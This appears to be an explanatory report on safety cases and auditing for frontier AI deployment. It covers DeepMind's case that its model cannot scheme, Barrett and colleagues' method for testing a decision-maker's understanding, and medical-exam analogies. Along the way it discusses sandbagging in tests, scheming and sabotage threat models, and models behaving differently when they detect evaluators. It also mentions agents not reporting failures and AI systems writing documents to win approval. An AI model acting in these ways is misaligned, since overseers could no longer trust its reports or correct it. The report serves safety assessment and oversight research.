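1. To cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims, a model would need to be as good at stealth as the best humans, and would also need a basic awareness of its own situation.
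2. The model lacked at least one of these abilities, as shown by its results on test tasks.

The reviewers found the case unusually explicit and commended DeepMind for publishing it. They then tried to show that it failed, which is a good way to counter the confirmation bias of a case's writers, though it biases the reviewers too.

The first step relies on the premise that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally good at hiding what they do. The reviewers answer with two accidents in which nobody hid anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after faulty software sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes.

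CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight lost less than a billion dollars, the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. DeepMind could reply that its claim concerned deliberate harm, while both incidents were mistakes. But if one careless change can get past ordinary controls and do that much damage, a deliberate one might too, without a long campaign of deception.

On the second step, the reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model did poorly on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. They also noted that DeepMind had not ruled out that the model had underperformed deliberately.

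Much of the difficulty was that the case's scope and purpose were unclear. DeepMind had not defined severe harm. It had not said whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers could not tell whether anyone had used the case to make a decision or whether it was research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which is harsh if it was research. They say its gaps reflect the state of the field more than any fault specific to DeepMind.

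A customer could not have relied on this case even if every statement in it were true. It covered only use inside Google under Google's own oversight, which a customer who buys the model does not get. Barrett and colleagues argue that this made it a case about control, not inability. The harm threshold, which was too high for their invented robotics company, would be far too high for a hospital. The reviewers' alternative to a billion dollars was at least a hundred deaths, but the medical director has to worry about a single death. DeepMind also listed several unresolved doubts, and it expected the case to hold for the near future without explaining how large the remaining risk was or why it was acceptable.

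It was also unclear whether the case covered honest mistakes, which are more likely than scheming to harm the director's hospital. And the case could become outdated quickly. It relied on the model lacking certain abilities, and developers are working to give models some of those abilities because they make products more useful.

### Safety cases for components

Carmakers and railways also use parts from other companies. The supplier of a safety-critical part often cannot know which vehicle the part will end up in, so it makes a limited claim and states the conditions under which the claim holds. Railway engineers call these "safety application conditions". The car industry's standard has a category for such parts, "safety element out of context", and they come with assumptions of use. Suppliers of industrial control equipment state the conditions in a safety manual.

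Barrett and colleagues want frontier developers to do the same. A component safety case for a model would state the assumptions behind each claim and what the customer must do to keep them true. It would describe the model's known failures and how often they occur, so that customers don't have to discover them for themselves. It would also apply to one identified version of the model. For the discharge agent, a condition might be that the surrounding software must detect when the model has failed to open a document, because the model may not report this. The supplier would have to build that check, and the director could ask to see it work.

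This would partly solve a problem that Bloomfield and Rushby raised, which is that the developer of a general-purpose model does not know where people will use it. A developer can state its assumptions without knowing what a hospital ward looks like. But it could also write conditions that sound responsible and are mainly meant to protect itself. For example, "A qualified person must verify every output" shifts the whole risk to the signing doctor, and the hospital cannot learn from it which outputs need the most care. A useful condition is one that a customer could fail to meet and could find out it had not met.

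It is also unclear what the central claim of such a case could be. A claim that the model cannot cause harm, whatever the controls around it, would help customers most, but Barrett and colleagues expect it to become untenable for the most capable models. They know of no case arguing that a model is safe in every setting because its aims are sound. For now, suppliers have to design their own controls and argue for them, which is difficult and expensive for a small company.

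### Relying on auditors

The director might prefer to rely on an outsider who has examined the developer. On 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside frontier AI companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Krywko reports several doubts about this proposal in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

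Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that auditors mainly need access to people, and that a million documents are as useless to them as none. That fits the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, in which outside investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents.

Closer access may make auditors less independent. An evaluator who works in the company's offices and socialises with its staff will find it harder to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, a professor emerita of law, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Under Amodei's proposal, Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, though it could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Edwards expects decisions about redaction to be political and commercial. These objections conflict, since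 an auditor kept away from the staff to stay independent will miss whatever nobody wrote down. Rotating the evaluators, and having someone outside the company decide disputed redactions, might ease both problems.

The model may also behave differently with auditors. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, kept the tasks the same but varied who the user appeared to be. The model's answers tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to be an AI lab employee. The effects were small on average, but newer models no longer show in their written reasoning that they have recognised the person. Chiodo concludes that auditors have to sample the model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling does not reveal new problems before they happen.

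Auditors are also short of people and time. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, and that nobody can audit a role the team lacks. The review of DeepMind's case took six people about a day a week for three months and produced only a first response. A three-month review that began the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra would have ended after GPT-6.2 Astra came out.

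Even a good audit achieves little if nobody has to act on it. The voluntary accord that technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September provides for external assessment and for oversight by an independent committee of each company's board. But *The AI control gap* (Vellante, 2026) points out that the accord creates no public authority that can demand access, set conditions or impose penalties. Each company's own board would decide how to respond to a bad report. The accord may still be worth having, because a director whom an assessor has clearly warned cannot later claim ignorance.

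The medical director cannot commission an audit of a frontier model, but can apply Goldman's tests to an auditor's report. The report should state which version of the model the auditors examined, who paid for the work, whether they ran their own tests or only reviewed the developer's, and what they asked to see but were not given. The director can also ask whether these auditors have ever told a client not to proceed. If they have approved every system they examined, their approval of this one should do very little to change the director's mind.

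## Stating and testing a decision-maker's understanding

The medical director can ask auditors whether they have ever told a client not to proceed. Somebody should be able to ask the director equally awkward questions. The director relies on a pharmacist, an engineer and a stack of documents, and may sincerely believe that together these are enough.

In April 2026, Bloomfield proposed two documents that would make such questions possible. An Understanding Basis is a structured argument that the available understanding is sufficient for a specific decision. A Personal Understanding Statement is a decision-maker's testable claim about what they understand, what they do not, and whether the gap matters. In August, Barrett and colleagues published a procedure for writing both, along with two trials of it.

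The hospital needs both documents because one can be good while the other is poor. The pharmacist and the supplier's engineer could write an excellent Basis that the director cannot follow, or the director could fully understand one that contains a serious mistake.

### From a safety case to a verdict

Suppose the small scheme has gone well, and the director must now decide whether the agent may draft prescriptions for all 200 weekly discharges. The procedure has five stages:

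- Stage A: The hospital checks that it has a safety case, a specific decision and a named person who will answer for it. It also writes down what the decision is for, how critical it is and what an error would cost.
- Stage B: The people who know the subject, here the pharmacist and the engineer, turn the safety case into an Understanding Basis. They also say where their own understanding is thin.
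- Stage C: The director studies the Basis, takes tests on it and writes a Personal Understanding Statement.
- Stage D: The director takes any concerns back to the experts. They may revise the Basis, or the director may defer to somebody on stated grounds or withhold the decision. The decision itself can also change.
- Stage E: The director's understanding receives a verdict of sufficient, sufficient subject to reservations, or insufficient. The hospital keeps the test results and other records so that an outsider can inspect them.

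A verdict of "insufficient" means the director is not ready to decide, even if the agent is safe. Barrett and colleagues leave open who should give the verdict. A deputy who depends on the director for promotion would be a poor choice, so the hospital's board might ask a pharmacist from another hospital.

### What the Understanding Basis contains

The experts first check internal coherence: whether the parts of the safety case agree and together support its main claim. They then check that each step follows from the evidence, look for defeaters (reasons the argument could be wrong), and judge how much doubt remains. At the hospital, the safety argument might assume that a doctor spends five minutes checking each draft, while the staffing plan allows one minute. Each figure looks reasonable on its own, so a reader would notice the conflict only by comparing the two documents. The word "checked"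 could also be misunderstood if the supplier's software marks a draft as checked once a doctor has opened it.

They also check whether anyone reached agreement by leaving things out. Barrett and colleagues suggest asking, for example, whether the writers have smoothed over an expert's dissent or explained away anomalies too easily.

In tethering, the experts record where each piece of evidence came from, how much they trust it and how strongly it supports the claim. For example, a one-week count of the wrong doses the hospital's doctors caught would be weaker evidence about an ordinary week if the doctors knew about the count.

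Next, the experts list the simplifications in the argument and decide whether each is a felicitous falsehood, a useful assumption or a reason for doubt. Three from the hospital's case might be:

- "Doctors work like a filter that lets one wrong dose in ten through." This is false, because the share varies with the doctor and the hour. But it shows how harm depends on both the agent's errors and the doctors' attention, so it may be a felicitous falsehood for planning the scheme.
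- "The supplier will keep the current model until March." This is a useful assumption. It may turn out to be true, and the hospital can plan around it in the meantime.
- "A signature means that the doctor has read the draft." This is not true enough for a safety argument, so the experts should record it as a defeater.

Finally, the experts compare the Basis with sources outside the project, looking for agreement and surprises. Barrett and colleagues call this external coherence. For example, the safety case and the hospital's rules for newly qualified doctors might both call for a second person to check high-risk drugs. But the rules might bar new doctors from prescribing some drugs in their first month, whereas the agent would draft prescriptions for those drugs from its first day. There may be a good reason for the difference, and the experts should have to give it.

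### What the director states and how to test it

The main claim of a Personal Understanding Statement is "My understanding is sufficient to make decision D, on the basis of UB", where UB is the Understanding Basis. The director supports it with a claim about each of the four things a decision-maker has to understand: why this decision and not another, the consequences of error, the system in its setting, and the safety argument. For each, the director has to show five capabilities:

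- reason, by tracing how the main claims follow from the evidence and picking out the most important ones;
- explain, by turning the formal argument into an account in the director's own words;
- predict, by saying what would happen if something changed;
- challenge, by finding new doubts and noticing where a simplification does too much work;
- revise, by saying how the argument or the decision would have to change in response to new evidence.

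That makes twenty combinations. The director might fill in the five for the safety argument like this:

| Capability | The director's entry | A question to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | "The case fails if doctors stop catching wrong doses. The blocking program cannot replace them, because it lets through doses that are too low." | Which claim could you least afford to lose, and what else would fail with it? |
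| Explain | "I can tell a patient's family how we check a draft and what the checks miss." | Tell a ward receptionist, without notes, how a wrong dose could still reach a patient. Can the receptionist then explain it to somebody else? |
| Predict | "If outside results arrive as scanned letters, the agent will miss some, mostly for patients transferred from other hospitals." | We have changed ten of these thirty invented records. Which drafts will be wrong? |
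| Challenge | "The doctors in our trial knew we were counting errors, so they may have read more carefully than usual." | Somebody has planted errors in this summary of the safety case. Can you find them without using AI? |
| Revise | "If doctors miss more than one planted error in ten, I will go back to 20 patients a week." | Night doctors turn out to miss half of the wrong doses. What do you change tonight, and what would make you change it back? |

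Barrett and colleagues designed demanding tests of this kind. In one, an expert prepares six changes to the system and keeps them secret until the test. To pass, the decision-maker must predict the effects of at least five correctly or with good reasoning. In another, the decision-maker has 90 minutes to find doubts that nobody has recorded, using prompts such as "partial", "deferred" and "assumed". The prompts come from a technique that safety engineers use to search for hazards.

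Several other tests are much weaker because decision-makers mark their own answers. In one, they say how they would react if they learned that the experts they deferred to had not understood a risk either. People who overestimate their understanding will probably overrate their answers too.

### Recording what the director does not grasp

The director also keeps a list of gaps in their own understanding. For each one, they record how well they understand the subject and whether the decision depends on understanding it.

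| Item | The director's grasp | Does the decision depend on it? | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the neural network arrives at a dose | Its role only | No, if the checks catch wrong doses whatever their cause | Nothing |
| How the pharmacist set the maximum doses | Its role only | Yes | The director defers to the head of pharmacy and records why |
| Whether night doctors read the drafts | Not at all | Yes | The agent does not draft at night until the hospital has measured this |

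This is a sensible way to admit ignorance and still decide. Barrett and colleagues call a gap in knowledge that does not affect the decision "felicitous ignorance". If the gap does affect the decision, the director has to close it, have good reason to defer to somebody else, or not decide.

People who do not understand something may also misjudge whether it matters, which is a weakness of this approach. In the first trial, one participant recorded that the decision did not depend on the AI model's internal architecture, but added "IIUC", short for "if I understand correctly". The hospital could reduce this risk by having the pharmacist and the engineer make the second judgement separately, then discuss with the director any entry they disagree on.

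The director should also write down any unease, even without a reason for it. Bloomfield thinks a sense that something doesn't fit may reveal an unexamined assumption. Suppose the director is uneasy that the agent appears to make fewer errors at weekends. The director investigates and finds a defeater: nobody records errors at weekends because no pharmacist is working. If the explanation had been harmless, the director would have recorded that instead. A lack of unease is not evidence of anything, because a director who has badly misunderstood the agent may still feel comfortable.

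### The trial with an invented robotics company

Barrett and colleagues first tested the procedure on RobotCorp, an invented company whose robots work beside people in places such as car factories. Its chief executive wants to use a coding agent to write the robots' software faster. The agent runs on Gemini 2.5, which the researchers chose because Google DeepMind had published a safety case about it. Because Gemini 2.5 dates from 2025, the trial provides little information about today's models.

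The four participants had backgrounds in safety engineering, decision strategy, autonomous vehicles and philosophy, and worked for twelve weeks with support from a team leader and the method's originator. Arcadia Impact, which ran the programme, had advertised unpaid places at eight hours a week. At that rate, the four would have worked about 384 hours in total, or roughly ten weeks of full-time work for one person.

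RobotCorp wanted the chance of unacceptable harm over three months to be below 1 in 10,000. Unacceptable harm meant any death, more than one casualty or a loss above $10 million. The team allotted half of that risk to human malice and a quarter each to the agent's mistakes and to scheming. They detailed only part of the scheming argument and left malice and mistakes to other safety cases. By the rule of three, showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 from a record without such harm alone would take 30,000 three-month periods, or 7,500 years, so RobotCorp would have to rely mostly on argument.

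The original decision was whether RobotCorp should use Gemini 2.5 throughout the company. RobotCorp could not resolve the team's doubts about DeepMind's case, so the team narrowed the decision to a coding agent for the product developers. They also widened the system to include how the company checks code and how the robots limit harm if bad code gets through. The new safeguards existed only on paper, and the team had no evidence that they would work. They therefore changed the decision again, to whether the company should pay to build the safeguards and gather the evidence, and left the decision about deployment for later. Responsibility for the decision also moved from the chief executive to the head of product development.

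Barrett and colleagues regard these changes as the trial's main result, because looking for gaps in understanding led the team to redesign the system and the decision. This is useful if it stops a company from deploying something nobody understands. The changes made the decision less dangerous, but the team did not show that it was a good one. They had not compared the cost of the safeguards with the money the agent would save, which is central to a funding decision, or worked through the alternatives they named, such as training the programmers or outsourcing the work.

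### The doubts that stayed open

The team listed 18 doubts about RobotCorp's safety case, and 17 remained unresolved in some form. They resolved the other by withdrawing an assumption from DeepMind's case that oversight works equally well on AI if it works on human employees. No measurement could have shown this assumption to be false, and the team wrote that "An argument that cannot fail isn't helping the case." They replaced it with a testable claim about the share of deliberately planted bad code that the company's checks would catch.

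Eleven of the unresolved doubts concerned the argument that the model was incapable of scheming. For instance, the model might have recognised that it was being tested, and the tests might have underestimated what it could do with extra tools. The team planned to remove this argument from the next version. That would leave six doubts:

- The agent might act faster than the people and systems overseeing it can respond.
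- Several safeguards might share a weakness and fail together.
- One safeguard had no precedent, so nobody knew how well to expect it to work.
- Nobody had derived the target of 1 in 10,000 or assessed how confident the company could be of meeting it.
- Employees might change their behaviour in unforeseen ways as they got used to the agent.
- Staff whom the company had barred from using the agent might use it without anyone noticing.

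The team rated three of these as highly serious: the agent's speed, the shared weakness and the change in employees' behaviour. They had a partial answer on speed, because the company would check code before adding it to a product. They thought neither more evidence nor better arguments could resolve the doubt about employees' behaviour. Removing the argument about the model's abilities shortens the list but makes the safety case depend more on safeguards that nobody has built.

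### What the team found outside AI

The team found some of the trial's most useful ideas while searching for external coherence. A scheming AI system resembles an employee who secretly works against the company, so the team read guidance on insider risk from the UK government's National Protective Security Authority, which advises organisations on security.

Both the guidance and RobotCorp's case described sabotage as a serious risk, but the comparison also revealed unexpected gaps in the case. The team had paid little attention to leaks of commercial secrets. They had not considered that the agent might influence employees or make a malicious employee more capable. They also had not considered that the agent might help an outsider get into the company's systems, because they had left misuse to a separate safety case.

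The guidance also treats motivation, along with capability and opportunity, as necessary for malicious behaviour. RobotCorp's case contained little about motivation because the team assumed that the agent's aims were bad and concentrated on stopping it. This assumption is cautious, but it doesn't help the company judge how likely the agent is to attempt malicious behaviour.

The team ran out of time to follow up these surprises, which might have changed both the system and the safety case. Even so, the hospital director could try a similar search, spending an afternoon reading how hospitals supervise locum doctors, who also arrive without knowing the wards, and asking why the agent should face fewer checks.

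### The second trial

In the second trial, Barrett and colleagues tested whether their method still worked when the stakes were extreme and the system did not yet exist. They used the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity will die out if anyone builds artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) with current techniques, and they propose an international treaty to prevent this.

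They divided the book's argument into four claims:

1. Developers can reach superintelligence with current techniques.
2. Systems trained in this way will not have aims compatible with human survival.
3. Such a system could overpower human oversight.
4. The first lethal failure would be final, so people could not learn from it.

Even if all four claims are true, they justify signing the treaty now only if a treaty is also the best way to prevent the catastrophe and cannot wait. The team found that the book argues for these two further points much less fully. The team also noticed that the choice between signing and not signing leaves out the possibility of safer training methods and other routes to catastrophe, such as people misusing less capable AI.

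It was unclear whether "the system" meant today's frontier models, a future superintelligence or the international competition that drives AI development. The team thought they could describe today's models and the competition reasonably well, but would have to rely on assumptions about superintelligence.

They used this difficulty to distinguish four situations:

| Situation | What the evidence can support |
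|---|---|
| The system exists and people can test it directly | Claims about the system itself |
| It exists, but nobody can test it exhaustively | Claims about the conditions tested, extended by theory and experience of similar systems |
| It does not exist yet, but is of a familiar kind | An argument from earlier systems, components and established theory |
| Nothing like it has existed | Mostly theories and analogies, which experts dispute |

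The team placed RobotCorp's plan in the third row and superintelligence in the fourth. The discharge agent seems to belong in the second, since the hospital can test it but not on every kind of patient. For the last two situations, the team recommended deploying gradually or developing in steps, so that understanding increases along the way. This is also good advice for the hospital, which could add one ward at a time.

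The trial also exposed a weakness in the method, because whether a simplification is accepted can depend on who judges it. The team accepted none of the four candidates for RobotCorp as felicitous falsehoods, but accepted all four for the book, though they had doubts about one. The accepted ones included the idea that people should model AI systems as seeking power if they were trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for completing goals. This is one of the most disputed points in the debate. The team cite theory and experiments in its favour, but someone sceptical of the book could follow the same steps and reject it. It would have been informative to have a second team judge the same simplifications without seeing the first team's verdicts.

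Barrett and colleagues did not have time to write a Personal Understanding Statement for this decision. They expect a head of government would focus on whether someone else really understands the argument. They also suggest new tests for scope insensitivity, people's tendency to react to a very large harm much as they would to a smaller one.

### How much the trials show

Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet taken their tests of understanding, and that they have not established whether the tests are practical or can measure what a person understands. They report devising tests for all five capabilities and all four things to be understood, but the entry for revising the safety argument reads "Test not yet developed". They suspect that prediction will be especially important, which seems likely because someone can check a prediction against what happens.

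The team was also assessing its own method, which a co-author had devised. The participants who built RobotCorp's Understanding Basis also played the decision-makers, and a real executive would have found the documents much harder to follow. Because RobotCorp does not exist, the team could not check its conclusions against the behavior of real robots.

Without a comparison group, we cannot tell how much the method contributed. Four capable people who spent 384 hours on an ordinary safety review might also have narrowed the decision and read about insider risk. Barrett and colleagues reply that their extra analyses revealed assumptions and doubts not evident from the safety argument alone. This is plausible, especially for the search outside AI, but they themselves judged what had been evident.

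Their better evidence comes from writing the Personal Understanding Statements. Each of the four participants took one of the four things to be understood. The one who took the choice of decision recorded no gaps, but the other three did, even though they had worked on the case for weeks. One of the three admitted to having no grasp of how the team had arrived at 1 in 10,000 or of what would be lost by delaying, and recorded that the decision depended on both. Under the method's rules, a decision-maker with those gaps would have to close them, defer to someone or refuse to decide, but the published trial ends before any verdict. Another participant wrote that a good argument can produce "the feeling of understanding faster than the understanding actually arrives". This fits the experiments in which people rated their understanding of something lower after trying to explain it.

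### Whether the statement would become paperwork

A Personal Understanding Statement could become a paperwork exercise, as the Nimrod's safety case did. A consultant could write one for the director, and a language model could generate many, each with a few plausible admissions of ignorance. Bloomfield recognizes the danger that automation "merely industrializes persuasive paperwork", but his own proposal adds two more documents.

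Barrett and colleagues answer that people should use the statement throughout a project, so that it affects what the experts investigate, instead of signing it at the end. They also want decision-makers to defend the case without AI help and to find the faults in a plausible but flawed AI-written document. They see these tests as protection against documents that a person or an AI system has written to win approval. An AI system could realistically do this when it is under review and also writes descriptions and tests of its own work.

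The answers are convincing for live tests but less so for the written statement. A director can't have a consultant take their place in a ten-minute conversation with a sceptical pharmacist. The written entries are useful mainly because they give the pharmacist something to ask about. If the hospital has to scale back the method, it should keep the tests and the register and shorten everything else.

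The tests would also take time. If each of the twenty combinations took half an hour, they would take the director ten hours, and somebody would have to prepare and mark them. That much work seems reasonable if the agent will draft for 200 patients a week. For 20 patients, it seems excessive, and the five questions in the hospital's table would probably be enough.

### What medical examinations suggest

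Medicine has long used a similar test. *Variation in Oral Board Examination Accommodations Among Specialties* reports that written board examinations in the United States largely test knowledge, while oral ones assess whether candidates can describe how to manage a patient in a given case. The director who had memorised the supplier's report might have passed a written examination without knowing how to handle a particular case.

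There is some evidence that the difference matters. *Effectiveness of Written and Oral Specialty Certification Examinations to Predict Actions* (Zhou, Sun and Culley, 2017) studied anaesthesiologists who started training between 1971 and 2011. Those who passed both the written and oral examinations were less likely to face later action against their medical licences than those who passed only the written one. Those who passed only the written examination were no less likely to face such action than those who passed neither.

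The American Board of Anesthesiology's *ABA FSMB study finds correlation between success on oral board exam* (2017) presents this correlation as evidence that its oral examination measures something the written one doesn't. The board runs the examination, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Doctors who pass may also be more conscientious to begin with. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* finds a similar link in Britain. It also describes an American study of doctors who had trained abroad, in which those with poorer results in the licensing examination had higher patient death rates a decade later. Researchers can't randomly let some doctors skip the examination, so it is hard to establish what causes these patterns.

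Oral examinations also have well-known faults. *Structured approaches to improving outcomes of oral exam* (Torab-Miandoab, Ghafourifard and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 102 studies and found that the most common problem was differences between examiners. Examinations with set questions and marking schemes were more reliable than free conversation, but agreement between examiners still ranged from 0.47 to 0.82, where 1 is perfect. *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region*, which covers German-speaking countries, describes how first impressions and one striking quality can influence an examiner's whole judgement. A confident medical director would benefit from both effects, particularly if the examiner worked for the hospital. Asking more questions and having several examiners mark independently makes the result more reliable.

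The examiners interviewed for *The general practice specialist examination* thought they could tell whether a candidate met the minimum standard, though they doubted that their examination was objective or reliable. A minimum standard may be all the hospital needs, since it only has to decide whether the director understands enough.

Medical certificates can also expire. The American Board of Anesthesiology (2018) reports that, among 15,486 doctors studied, those who met its requirements for keeping certification current were less likely to face discipline. A director's understanding of an AI system will go out of date much faster than a doctor's training, so the statement should lapse whenever the supplier changes the model.

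The comparison with medicine is limited because examiners there see thousands of candidates, know most of the right answers and can learn over decades which results predict later problems. The director would take a unique exam about one agent, and nobody knows the answers to some of the questions. Many of the proposed tests also compare the decision-maker's answers with the experts' analysis. A director who has spotted a mistake in that analysis could therefore lose marks for a correct answer, although Barrett and colleagues let people defend a different answer.

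Pilots and nuclear reactor operators take a more suitable test in simulators, where an examiner can introduce a fault and watch what they do. The hospital could build a modest version from invented patient records. The examiner would change how a ward records kidney results, show the director a week of drafts and complaints, and see whether the director switches the agent off.

### A study that would test the method

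Researchers could test the method by building several AI prescribing systems for simulated hospitals and hiding a dangerous flaw in half of them. They would then know which systems a decision-maker ought to reject. They could recruit hospital managers and senior pharmacists who have approved equipment or software before, and divide them at random into three groups:

- One group would receive a system card, test results and a safety case.
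- Another would receive the same documents and spend several hours discussing them freely with an expert.
- The last would receive the same documents and spend the same time with the expert on an Understanding Basis and a Personal Understanding Statement, including the tests.

The study needs the group with free discussion, because without it any improvement might come just from spending longer on the decision. Each person would then approve or reject a system and predict how it would behave after a change. The researchers who mark the predictions should not know which group anyone was in or have a stake in the method.

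The study should measure how often people approve flawed systems and how often they reject sound ones, because a method that only made people more wary would reduce approvals of flawed systems without helping people tell them from sound ones. Suppose people in the discussion group approved 60% of flawed systems and the method reduced this to 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the researchers would need about 100 people in each group to judge a flawed system.

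They could also ask all participants to rate their own understanding of the system before deciding. If scores on the tests of understanding predicted good decisions better than these ratings did, hospitals would have a reason to use the tests. If well-written statements predicted good decisions no better than poorly written ones, hospitals could stop asking for polished statements and spend the time on the tests.
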